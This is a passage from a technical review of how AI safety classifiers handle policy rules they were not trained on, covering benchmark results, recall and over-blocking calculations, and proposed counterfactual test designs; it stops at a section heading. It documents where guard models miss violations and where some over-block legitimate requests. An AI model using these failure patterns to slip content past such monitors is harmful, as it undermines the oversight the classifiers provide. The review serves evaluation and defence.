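Errors in the clause set can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the judge wrongly puts some allowed exchanges into the set. Let *e* be their share, *B* the rate at which the classifier flags them, and *R* its true recall on the clause. Then

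measured recall = (1 − *e*)*R* + *eB*.

In an invented example, 10% of the set is really allowed, the classifier flags 5% of those exchanges, and its true recall is 0.85. The measured recall is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.77. A classifier that enforced the added clause as well as its trained clauses would appear to do eight points worse on it, even though it was right to pass nearly all the exchanges that caused the shortfall. With the same *R* and *B*, an error share of 15% would produce all twelve points.

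WildGuard's result partly limits how much label errors can explain. If 15% of the PKU-SafeRLHF clause set were really allowed, WildGuard could reach 0.91 only by flagging every true violation and at least 40% of the allowed exchanges. That rate of over-blocking is high but possible here, because the allowed exchanges that a judge mistakes for violations will tend to combine an alarming request with a reply that doesn't refuse. WildGuard would also flag those exchanges if it relies on the shortcut described earlier. If it flagged only 5% of the allowed exchanges, the error share could be at most about 9.5%, and label errors could explain up to about eight of the twelve points.

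The trained clauses also have label errors, which lower their measured recall. Label errors can therefore inflate the gap only if the commitment-clause set has more of them. It seems reasonable to expect that it does, because the judge must decide both whether the request is harmful and whether the response accepts it, but nobody has measured this.

The judge can also miss real violations of the clause, which would hide part of the gap. Suppose it misses one in ten, all subtle cases, and the classifier flags only 30% of those. If measured recall on the other nine-tenths is 0.72, true recall is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.68.

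The rubric's wording may matter as much as the choice of judge model. Lim, Choi and Kim, in *Reliable to Expressive*, cite evaluations in which changes in style alone moved safety judges' false-negative rates by as much as 0.24. That is the largest change reported and may not apply to GPT-5-Nano, but it is twice the gap in question. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that any single judge has biases and suggest a panel of several. A panel would reduce errors peculiar to one model, but it would not help where all the models interpret an ambiguous rule the same way or where the rubric does not specify which rule to name.

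### A clause set labelled by people

Human annotators could settle most of this by labeling a few thousand exchanges. For each one, they would answer separately whether the request is harmful, whether the response agrees to help with it, and whether the response itself contains harmful content. The researcher would then use the answers to work out which rules each exchange violates. Agreeing to help with a harmful request violates only the commitment-to-assist clause if the response contains no harmful content, and both rules if it does. The researcher should report recall separately for these two groups, which removes the unknown *b* from the calculation.

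The annotators should not see the verdict of GPT-5-Nano or any classifier. The sample should include exchanges that GPT-5-Nano passed, because otherwise the violations it missed will not be found. At least three people should label each exchange. The annotators of WildGuard's test set agreed only moderately on whether a response was harmful, so researchers should publish agreement for each of the three questions as well as the final verdict.

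Existing datasets may not contain enough agreements without harmful content, so researchers may have to write some. They could pair each harmful request with a refusal, a bare agreement, an agreement followed by harmless text, and a full answer. Because the request stays the same, a difference in subject can't explain a difference in recall between the responses. The set should also include agreements to harmless requests, so that a classifier that blocks every "Sure" gets a high over-blocking rate.

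The test also needs enough exchanges to measure the gap in recall precisely. If the true recalls are 0.84 and 0.72, 200 violations in each group give a 95% interval of about eight percentage points either side of the measured gap, which is too wide to tell a serious gap from a minor one. With about 800 in each group, the interval narrows to four points either side.

Addressing two limits of the original study would require new data. Sandoval and Topcu tested a single added clause, so their twelve-point result is weak evidence about a rule against offering refunds, or any other clause that introduces a new subject. Their exchanges also all end after one reply, but much of the case for the commitment-to-assist clause depends on what an assistant does next. A multi-turn version would run the classifier at the point where the assistant agrees, then continue the conversation and record whether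 harmful content or a harmful action followed. This would measure recall separately for agreements that led to harm and those that did not.

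## Benchmarks that compare seen and unseen policies

The twelve-point gap concerns a single added clause, but other researchers have tested classifiers on whole policies unlike those in their training data. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) paired each of five guard models with a general instruction-tuned model of the same family and about the same size. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow written instructions on any task.

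One benchmark treats the MLCommons hazard taxonomy as the seen policy. An unseen policy either has categories that MLCommons lacks or redefines existing ones for a specialised domain. Two of the benchmark's datasets follow the seen policy: Aegis 2.0, with about 1,960 safe and unsafe test prompts, and AILuminate, with 1,204 unsafe ones. Do-Not-Answer has 939 requests that a language model should refuse, some in seen categories such as illegal activity and some in unseen ones such as emotional over-reliance on a chatbot. FinancialRisk follows an unseen policy, with 2,333 test prompts and eight categories written for financial firms.

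For each dataset, Liu and colleagues replaced the category list in the guard model's prompt with that dataset's policy. The guard models classified only the user's prompt. AILuminate and Do-Not-Answer contain no safe prompts, so they can be used to measure recall but not over-blocking.

The first table gives recall, with the guard's figure before the general model's in each cell.

| Guard / general model | Aegis 2.0 (seen) | AILuminate (seen) | Do-Not-Answer (mixed) | FinancialRisk (unseen) |
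|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B / Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.67 / 0.98 | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.39 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.98 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma-2B / Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma-9B / Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
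| Granite-Guardian-8B / Granite-8B-Instruct | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.80 |

The second gives precision and F1, in the same order, for the two datasets that also contain safe prompts.

| Guard / general model | Aegis 2.0: precision | Aegis 2.0: F1 | FinancialRisk: precision | FinancialRisk: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B / Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
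| Llama-Guard-3-8B / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B / Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B / Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B / Granite-8B-Instruct | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.86 |

Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall falls from 0.66 on Aegis to 0.55 on FinancialRisk and 0.43 on Do-Not-Answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a recall of 0.90 on Aegis and at least 0.80 on the other two. On FinancialRisk, its precision is almost the same as Llama-Guard's (0.79 against 0.80), but it detects 28 more of every 100 violations.

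These figures come from the paper's tables, which differ in places from its text. In the text, Llama-Guard-3-8B's F1 falls from 0.76 on Aegis to 0.62 on FinancialRisk, but the table lists 0.77 and 0.65. The introduction mentions a drop of more than 24 points, but the largest drop in the table is 19 points, for ShieldGemma-2B.

One of the discrepancies affects a conclusion about naming the violated category, which Liu and colleagues also asked each model to do. They write that the gap between seen and unseen policies is more pronounced on this task, citing a fall in Llama-Guard-3-8B's F1 from 0.47 to 0.38, whereas the table shows a rise from 0.51 to 0.53. The two smallest guards get clearly worse at naming categories on FinancialRisk, but the other three change by two points or less.

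### How much of the fall comes from the policy

FinancialRisk differs from Aegis in its prompts as well as its policy, and its prompts may be harder. Harder prompts should also lower the recall of general models, which never had guard training, so their results give a rough way to allow for this. From Aegis to FinancialRisk, the five guards lost 17.6 points of recall on average, and the five general models lost 8.0, nearly half as much.

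The remaining 9.6 points are a better estimate of how much specialised training hurts performance on this policy. The extra loss ranges from 4 points for Llama-Guard-3-8B to 14 for ShieldGemma-2B and Granite-Guardian-8B. The estimate is still crude, because financial language may not be equally hard for a guard and its general counterpart. It is close to Sandoval and Topcu's twelve points, but the two numbers measure different things, so the similarity is not evidence for either.

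The label "seen" also fits some guards better than others. Llama Guard 3 was trained on the MLCommons taxonomy. According to Liu and colleagues' appendix, ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm and Granite Guardian covers the risks in an IBM catalogue. For these two, Aegis counts as seen only to the extent that its categories overlap with theirs.

An unseen policy doesn't always lower recall. MedSafetyBench has 900 unsafe medical prompts in categories drawn from the principles of medical ethics, which MLCommons doesn't cover. Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 68% of them, a slightly higher share than on either seen dataset.

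### Better judgement or a lower cut-off

The general models might have higher recall only because they flag more of everything. Precision and recall together can test this. With P for precision, and the same symbols as before for the share of violations (π), recall (R) and over-blocking (B),

B = [π / (1 − π)] × R × (1 − P) / P.

Both models in a pair have the same π, so it cancels out in the ratio of their over-blocking rates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly flags about 5.4 times as many safe prompts as Llama-Guard-3-8B on Aegis, but only about 1.6 times as many on FinancialRisk. Similar precision did hide some extra over-blocking, but the general model's recall comes with a much smaller relative increase in over-blocking on the unseen policy than on the seen one.

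An operator could also lower the guard's cut-off until it over-blocked as much as the general model. Estimating the guard's recall at that point requires the bell-curve assumption from the previous section and a value for π, the share of prompts that are violations. The 1B general model's scores imply that π is at most about 39% for FinancialRisk, and a somewhat lower share hardly changes the result. With the lower cut-off, Llama-Guard-3-8B would reach a recall of about 0.66 on FinancialRisk, well below the general model's 0.83. On Aegis, if about half the prompts are unsafe, it would reach about 0.93, slightly above the general model's 0.90.

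The guard therefore seems better than the other model at applying the policy it learned, but worse at applying the one it didn't. This reversal is stronger evidence of overfitting than the fall in F1, because neither harder prompts nor a cautious cut-off would easily produce it. But the calculation covers only one pair of models, and real scores may not follow the bell curves it assumes.

Liu and colleagues write that general models consistently outperform guards on unseen policies, but in their table Llama-Guard-3-1B does better than its general counterpart on FinancialRisk, with an F1 of 0.58 compared to 0.54. The general model's recall of 0.98 is of little use when 62% of its flags are wrong. A model this small may be unable to apply a long policy, in which case learning a fixed set of harms still helps.

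General models also did better in other tests, though the models compared were less closely matched. Li and colleagues found that guards tied to fixed taxonomies became much less accurate when the policies changed. On a benchmark of rules for web agents, GPT-4o beat both the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard and their own guard, but it is much larger than either.

### Which violations the guards miss

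Comparing miss rates across categories within one dataset avoids some of the problems of comparing datasets. On Do-Not-Answer, the models in Liu and colleagues' breakdown missed on average 75% of prompts in the category for misleading information, 70% for leaks of sensitive information, 67% for treating the chatbot as a human and 3% for illegal activity. On FinancialRisk, the highest miss rates were for impartiality (57%), which covers questions such as whether to buy a particular fund, and disclosure of confidential information (54%). The rates for personal data (17%) and remarks that could cause a scandal on social media (11%) were among the lowest.

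These averages cover seven models: one general model, two that Liu and colleagues trained, and four existing guards. The existing guards do worse than the averages, missing 84% of the misleading-information prompts and 5% of the illegal-activity prompts.

Liu and colleagues conclude that guards struggle most with categories furthest from their training policy. The overall ranking fits this conclusion, but some individual results don't. Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 74% of the hate-speech prompts and 71% of the adult-content prompts in Do-Not-Answer, and 47% of the defamation prompts in FinancialRisk, although MLCommons has a category for each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed 9% of the hate-speech prompts and none of the others, so the prompts were not especially obscure. A guard trained on a category can evidently still miss examples that another team collected under nearly the same name.

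The misleading-information category has a different problem. Its name describes a bad answer, and a question that invites such an answer may look harmless. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed 61% of these prompts. When a guard passes one, its output contradicts the dataset's label but may still be a reasonable classification of the question itself.

### The same content with and without the new policy

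FinancialRisk updates a dataset from an earlier Bloomberg study, *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025). Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues collected 10,400 user inputs and 7,340 system outputs from four exercises in which people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Most items have labels from at least three trained annotators. They ran each guard twice on the same items, once with its default policy and once with the financial categories added to its prompt, so the comparison can separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the content.

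| Guard | Recall on inputs: default / expanded | Recall on outputs: default / expanded | False alarms on ordinary queries: default / expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.2% / 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.5% / 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.10 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.25 | 0.0% / 32.8% |

Adding the rules raised Llama Guard 3's recall by one point on both inputs and outputs. The false alarm rate in the last column, measured on 649 legitimate questions that finance specialists wrote, rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The new text therefore changed some of the guard's verdicts, but mostly not the ones that were wrong.

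ShieldGemma's recall on inputs rose much more, to 0.35, but it also flagged 32.8% of the legitimate questions, so it was almost as likely to flag a legitimate question as a violation. The impartiality rule accounted for a little under half of the gain in recall, more than any other category, with its own recall rising from zero to 0.73. A guard that applies this rule by flagging questions about investments will catch the violations but also block much of the firm's normal business.

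Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that the guards did poorly because their developers fine-tuned them to recognise one taxonomy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) later found something similar for a newer guard, Llama Guard 4. Replacing its own taxonomy with the benchmark's policy list hardly changed how well the guard detected misuse.

Absolute recall differs widely between the two Bloomberg studies. With the financial policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 3 caught 23% of violating inputs in Gehrmann and colleagues' data and 55% in FinancialRisk. The later dataset omits three categories, including the large one for jailbreaks, but that explains only part of the difference, because recall in the social-media scandals category, which both datasets contain, was 25% in the first and 80% in the second. An operator can't use either overall figure to predict how a guard will perform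 on her own financial policy.

### Results across more domains

*POLY-GUARD* (2025) is the largest comparison by number of guards. Kang, Chen and colleagues tested 19 of them in eight domains. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies, had weakly safeguarded language models write examples that broke a given rule, and then had each example rewritten to comply, so the safe examples stay close in subject to the unsafe ones.

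Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall was 70% on cybersecurity, 49% on finance, 19% on education and 7.5% on code generation. On social media, precision averaged 0.70 across all the guards and recall averaged 0.48. Liu and colleagues also found higher precision than recall. Under Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity, which general safety taxonomies rarely mention.

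Some of these recall figures overstate how well the guards distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones. On finance, Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall of 49.0% and F1 of 49.6% imply a precision of about one half. If half of the finance examples are safe, as the pairing method intends, the guard did no better than random guessing, because it flagged safe and unsafe examples at about the same rate.

WildGuard is a counterexample because it caught 77% of the financial violations, with an implied precision of about 0.98, despite having a fixed taxonomy and no special training in finance. Broad training on harmful requests can evidently carry over to a new domain when the violations resemble harms it already covers, as fraud and money laundering probably do. However, *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard trained on finance, healthcare and law, reports that the guard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on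 prompts and 15.3% on responses, although on a test set that the same team built.

Kang and colleagues compare domains that differ in both prompts and rules. A low score on education may therefore reflect an unfamiliar policy, unfamiliar wording or both. Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that new prompts can lower accuracy even when the policy is familiar.

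The comparison by Artificial Analysis is often closer to what an operator choosing a product wants, but it provides little evidence about unseen policies. It averages F1 over three public datasets with 7,232 prompts in total. Artificial Analysis gave every guard that accepts a policy the same broad policy against familiar harms. It adapted the wording to each model's format but kept it unchanged across the datasets. The firm lists tests of policies supplied at run time as future work.

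The comparison also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the general gpt-oss models, each in two sizes, but they were prompted differently. The safeguard models received a full policy with definitions and worked examples, while the general models received a short classification instruction. Any difference in their results could therefore come from either the prompt or the training, and Artificial Analysis calls the general models an exploratory baseline. NVIDIA, the partner in the project, makes several of the guards in the comparison. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it publishes its prompts so others can check the set-up.

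### From harmful requests to agreements

Most of this evidence concerns prompts, but the commitment-to-assist clause concerns responses. If a user asks for help breaking into a flat, a prompt classifier returns the same label whether the assistant refuses or says "Sure, I can help with that". A guard could catch every violating prompt in FinancialRisk and still fail to flag every response that agrees to help without giving any. Artificial Analysis also left the response field empty, even for models that have one.

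The unseen policies also mostly add new subjects, such as investment advice, while the commitment-to-assist clause lowers the threshold for a violation within a familiar subject.

Gehrmann and colleagues' results on outputs come closer because they measure how guards judge responses under added rules. Llama Guard 3's recall of 0.13 is far below any result in Sandoval and Topcu's study. But the outputs were often long answers based on news and company filings, and spotting a breach in one can take knowledge of finance, whereas a one-line promise to help with a burglary is a much simpler text.

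*SafePyramid* has rules whose logic is more like that of the commitment-to-assist clause. The models it tests judge whole conversations, including the chatbot's side, and some of its rules make normally allowed behaviour a violation in certain circumstances. The clause similarly allows agreement unless the request is harmful. The first of the benchmark's three levels has rules that apply independently, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in terms of an invented framework that no model can have seen in training.

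A model scores an exact match when it names all the violated rules, usually five to seven of them, and no others.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

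With the whole policy in its prompt, the guard got only 2.0% of the conditional cases completely right. When given one rule at a time, together with the other rules relevant to it, the guard got 42.3% right. It therefore struggled much more with working through a policy of nearly 30 rules than with understanding a condition. The invented framework was hard for both models in both setups, so unfamiliar concepts are a problem for general models too.

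These scores can't be converted into recall on a single clause, because getting one rule out of 30 wrong is enough to fail an exact match. They do suggest that an operator could try giving a policy-reading classifier the commitment-to-assist clause in a separate call, along with the definition of a harmful request. This would require a second pass over each exchange.

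## Experiments that change the policy and keep the content fixed

In most comparisons of seen and unseen policies, a new policy comes with new prompts, so a fall in recall could come from either. A counterfactual policy test removes this ambiguity by keeping the conversation the same and editing the policy so that the correct verdict changes. If an airline's chatbot offers a refund, the conversation is a violation when the policy contains "do not offer refunds" and allowed when it doesn't. Because the conversation is identical in both runs, a classifier can reliably get both right only if its verdict depends on the rule.

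A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice, so it is right exactly once in each pair. Its accuracy is 50%, however well it recognises harm, and it never gets both verdicts right. A classifier that guesses at random, flagging with probability *p* each time, independently, gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. If a classifier gets both verdicts right in far fewer than 25% of pairs, this suggests that the content alone determines its verdict.

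### Removing a clause and adding one

A conversation that breaks one clause and no other has four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clause present | Correct | Missed violation |
| Clause absent | Over-blocking | Correct |

A removal test usually starts with a conversation that the training labels marked "unsafe", such as one with instructions for a burglary, and deletes the rule against it. The likely error is over-blocking, because the classifier was trained to flag such conversations and may keep doing so after the rule is gone. An addition test starts with a conversation that the classifier learned to pass, or never learned about, and adds a rule against it. The likely error is a missed violation, and the test shows whether the classifier can enforce a rule that its training labels didn't cover.

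Success at handling removed clauses is weak evidence of success at handling added ones, and vice versa. For example, a classifier that passes everything gets a perfect score after every removal and fails every addition. The commitment-to-assist clause is an addition, so removal results are only indirect evidence of how well a classifier would enforce it.

*SafePyramid* has rules of both types: exceptions, which can waive a violation, and conditions, which can create one. It applies three policies to each of its 1,000 conversations, but the average policy grows from 16 rules to 29 and then 33, so difficulty also changes. Once the benchmark introduces exceptions and conditions, most models make more errors on exception rules than on any other type, even though there are fewer of them than conditional rules (5,563 against 7,040). A common mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase resembles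 its condition. This can waive a rule that still holds, whereas a model persisting in an old habit would keep enforcing a rule that an exception had waived.

### Removing the violated rule

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner removal test on the small general model Qwen3-4B, a version of it that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and the specialised guard DynaGuard-8B. They deleted only the rules that an unsafe conversation broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". They also tried deleting the whole policy and, on a separate dataset, reordering the rules.

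| Model | F1, full policy | F1, no policy | Verdict changed to safe after removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rules reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | Below 6% | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | Below 6% | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | Below 6% | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% |

DynaGuard-8B kept its "unsafe" verdict in 64% of cases after the rule behind it was removed. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because a conversation can break another rule that the labels don't list. But the reasoning model changed its verdict in 82% of cases, which suggests that these unlisted violations are too rare to explain most of DynaGuard's failures.

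The 64% for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret, because this model flags so little to begin with. The share of all examples that a model correctly flags follows from its F1 and accuracy:

correctly flagged share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / [2 × (1 − F1)].

The F1 scores in the table match those that Li and colleagues report for their modified version of DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanies DynaGuard. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on that version is 63.05%, which together with its F1 score implies that it correctly flags about 7% of all examples. DynaGuard-4B correctly flags about 23%, so at least about 23% of the examples are violations. Qwen3-4B's recall is therefore at most about 30%, even with every rule in place.

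The 64% probably covers only conversations that Qwen3-4B flagged at first. If it covered all violations, the model would have flagged 36% of them after the removal and at most 30% before it, which makes little sense. If it covers only the flagged conversations, the rates for Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-8B describe different sets of conversations and can be compared only roughly. The reasoning model's results are better evidence that a model can follow a specific rule, because it flagged at least about half of the violations under the full policy and still changed most of its verdicts after the removal.

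Li and colleagues used these tests to motivate their own guard, LPG, which reasons in ten internal vectors instead of written text and identifies the rules that a conversation breaks. They conclude that fine-tuning on policies eroded an ability that general models retain. The experiment can't establish this because it includes only one specialised guard, DynaGuard, and doesn't compare it with its base model.

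The results for LPG itself are mixed. The modified DynaBench reorders the rules in half of the examples and deletes the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original benchmark to 59.5% on this version, while LPG's fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. But DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the modified version, almost the same as LPG.

### Needing a policy without following the rule

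Reordering a policy's rules tests the opposite case, in which verdicts should stay the same. If the rules are independent, their order doesn't affect what the policy forbids. Li and colleagues reordered the rules for 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides each label, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

DynaGuard's verdicts agreed across orderings on 86.7% of examples, compared with 79.6% for Qwen3-4B. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, so many of its changes must have corrected wrong verdicts, while DynaGuard's mostly turned right verdicts into wrong ones. Perhaps the original order placed the deciding rule where DynaGuard gives it the most weight. The original order can also lower a model's accuracy, since GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised guard, gained 6.4 points after reordering.

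Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations of these agreement rates, between 31 and 47 points, as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure depends only on its mean, so these figures add no information to the averages. A mean of *m* gives a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which for 86.7% is 34 points, the figure they report.

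Without any policy, F1 fell below 6% for all three models, including DynaGuard, because they passed nearly everything. Taken alone, this suggests that DynaGuard relies heavily on the policy, which seems to conflict with the earlier results.

Both results make sense if the classifier responds partly to the presence of a policy, regardless of which rules it contains. Suppose a classifier flags a conversation when the prompt contains a list of rules and the conversation looks like something that rules usually forbid. Without a list, it flags nothing, so its F1 collapses. If only the violated rule is removed, it still flags the conversation because the prompt still lists the other dozen or so rules.

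An operator who compares verdicts with and without the whole policy could therefore get false reassurance. Better checks are to delete one rule or to substitute a policy of the same length about unrelated subjects. If the classifier still flags the same conversations with the substitute policy, it is responding to the presence of a policy rather than its content.

Writing out the reasoning helped in both tests but was slow. On GuardSet-X, Qwen3-4B took about a quarter of a second per example, and the reasoning version took almost ten seconds.

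### The same test with images

PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, applies 28 policies to 265 images to make 2,000 test items, half of them violations. A recognisable face is allowed under the policy for social media but not under the one for street-view maps. A photograph of a passport is a violation on social media, but an identity-verification service allows it because the service accepts identity documents and bank cards, and nothing else. Each prompt combines seven policies, one for each category of risk, and an image that breaks any of them is a violation.

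Three models record observable facts about each image, such as whether a licence plate is visible, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A fixed logical rule for each policy then computes the label from those facts, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression of the image. People who judged the images without seeing the labels matched them 88% of the time on policies from the benchmark's training data and 90% on new ones.

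The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs in which the same image is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies the image correctly under both policies. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
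| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview (general) | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The three existing guards in the table score well below the 25% expected from coin-flipping, so they nearly always return the same verdict for an image under both policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 of 59.2 is lower than the 66.7 that a classifier would get by blocking every image.

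Two guards with almost the same Policy Shift Score can make opposite errors. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that GuardReasoner-VL-3B flags about 70% of violations and 66% of allowed images, while Llama Guard 4 flags about 13% and 10%. GuardReasoner usually errs by still blocking images that a policy allows, and Llama Guard by still passing images that a policy forbids. For an operator who adds a clause, missed violations are the main concern.

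DynaGuard's failure therefore also occurs with images, and not only in specialised guards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scores 4.8, also far below the coin-flipping level. Larger models score higher. Written reasoning also helps: it raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 4.4 to 17.8, but increased the time per image from under a tenth of a second to about 20 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which was trained on edited policies, scores highest, but its developers also built the benchmark.

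A model can also fail a pair because it misses evidence in the content, and keeping the content fixed does not prevent this. A model that overlooks a licence plate will allow the image under both policies, even if it understands them perfectly. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports that models found privacy, regulated goods and text in images harder than nudity and violence, which are easier to see.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The policies range from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. Each pair consists of a harmful image and a copy from which an image editor removed the harmful detail. Comparing verdicts within a pair tests whether a classifier responds to the content. To test whether it uses the policy, the verdicts on a single image are compared across all five policies.

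Under the most permissive policy, QwenGuard-7B still blocked 84% of the images, and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B blocked 53%. No image broke the policy, so every one of these verdicts was wrong. Across all five policies, QwenGuard-7B scored 32.8 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 48.7. (These are the paper's overall scores. A simple average of the five results gives 36.1 and 49.3.)

Llama Guard passed every image under the permissive policy, but its F1 was zero under three of the other four policies, so its result on the permissive policy reflects how little it flagged rather than how well it followed the policy. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the permissive policy alone, it also scored 100 on that policy and zero on the other four. Every label in that training set was "safe", so the model learned to output only that label.

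### Adding a clause about agreeing to help

*SingGuard* tests additions as well as removals. Its benchmark has 2,000 examples with new rules, covering all four combinations of the original verdict and the verdict under the new policy. Accuracy was 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and 74.15% for SingGuard's slower reasoning mode. If the four combinations are equally common, a classifier that always returned the correct original verdict would score 50%. Both models evidently made some use of the rules, but the average over the four combinations doesn't show how accurate they were on additions alone.

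None of these experiments adds a commitment-to-assist clause. Sandoval and Topcu ran each classifier once at its ordinary settings, so their twelve-point gap can't show whether Llama-Guard-3 would flag more agreements if its prompt included the clause. A researcher could test this by scoring the same exchanges twice, first under a content-only policy and then under the same policy with the clause added.

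| Fixed exchange | Correct without the clause | Correct with the clause | What an error with the clause would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, bare agreement | Pass | Flag | The classifier doesn't apply the clause |
| Harmful request, refusal | Pass | Pass | It flags the request whatever the reply |
| Harmless request, bare agreement | Pass | Pass | It reacts to the word "Sure" |
| Harmful request, full answer | Flag | Flag | It misses ordinary violations too |

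The refusals are the most important control. Adding any rule can make a classifier stricter in general, as happened when Gehrmann and colleagues added financial rules to Llama Guard 3's prompt. If a classifier starts to flag bare agreements and refusals alike, it hasn't applied the clause. Let *A* be the share of bare agreements to harmful requests that it flags and *C* the share of refusals, with a subscript 1 when the clause is present and 0 when it is absent. Then

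net effect of the clause = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀).

In a hypothetical example, the clause raises the share of agreements flagged from 20% to 70% and the share of refusals flagged from 2% to 12%. Subtracting the 10-point rise for refusals from the 50-point rise for agreements gives a net effect of 40 points.

The content-only policy should state that agreement without harmful content is allowed. Otherwise, a classifier that flags "Sure, I can help with that" may be reasonably interpreting a word such as "encourage". The researcher should also try a placebo, a clause of similar length about an irrelevant topic such as refunds, to measure the effect of extra text alone. Since reordering affected DynaGuard, the researcher should test the clause under study at several positions in the policy and in more than one wording.

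If a classifier passes a reply that only agrees to a harmful request, and does so under both policies, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful or that the reply agreed to it. An image guard can miss a licence plate in the same way. The researcher can check by asking the model those two questions separately. If it answers both correctly but its verdict doesn't change between policies, it is failing to apply the clause.

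This design needs fewer exchanges than a comparison between different sets of violations, because each exchange serves as its own baseline. Suppose the clause changes 14% of verdicts on 200 bare agreements from pass to flag and 2% from flag to pass. The share flagged rises by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points. For the same difference between two separate groups of 200, the interval would be about ±8 points.

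The full test works only for classifiers that accept a policy. Of Sandoval and Topcu's three classifiers, only Llama-Guard-3 does. WildGuard's template has no place for a policy, and Beaver just returns a score. If an operator's policy allows bare agreement but WildGuard flags it, the operator can't fix this by editing the policy.

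## Training experiments that aim at unseen clauses

Training can make a classifier's verdicts depend on the policy if the same text is labeled "safe" under one policy and "unsafe" under another, because the model then has to use the policy to get both labels right. Several teams have built training sets on this idea or looser versions of it. Their results are encouraging on rules about new subjects, but weaker on new rules that forbid something the classifier had learned to allow.

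### Augmented Policy Training

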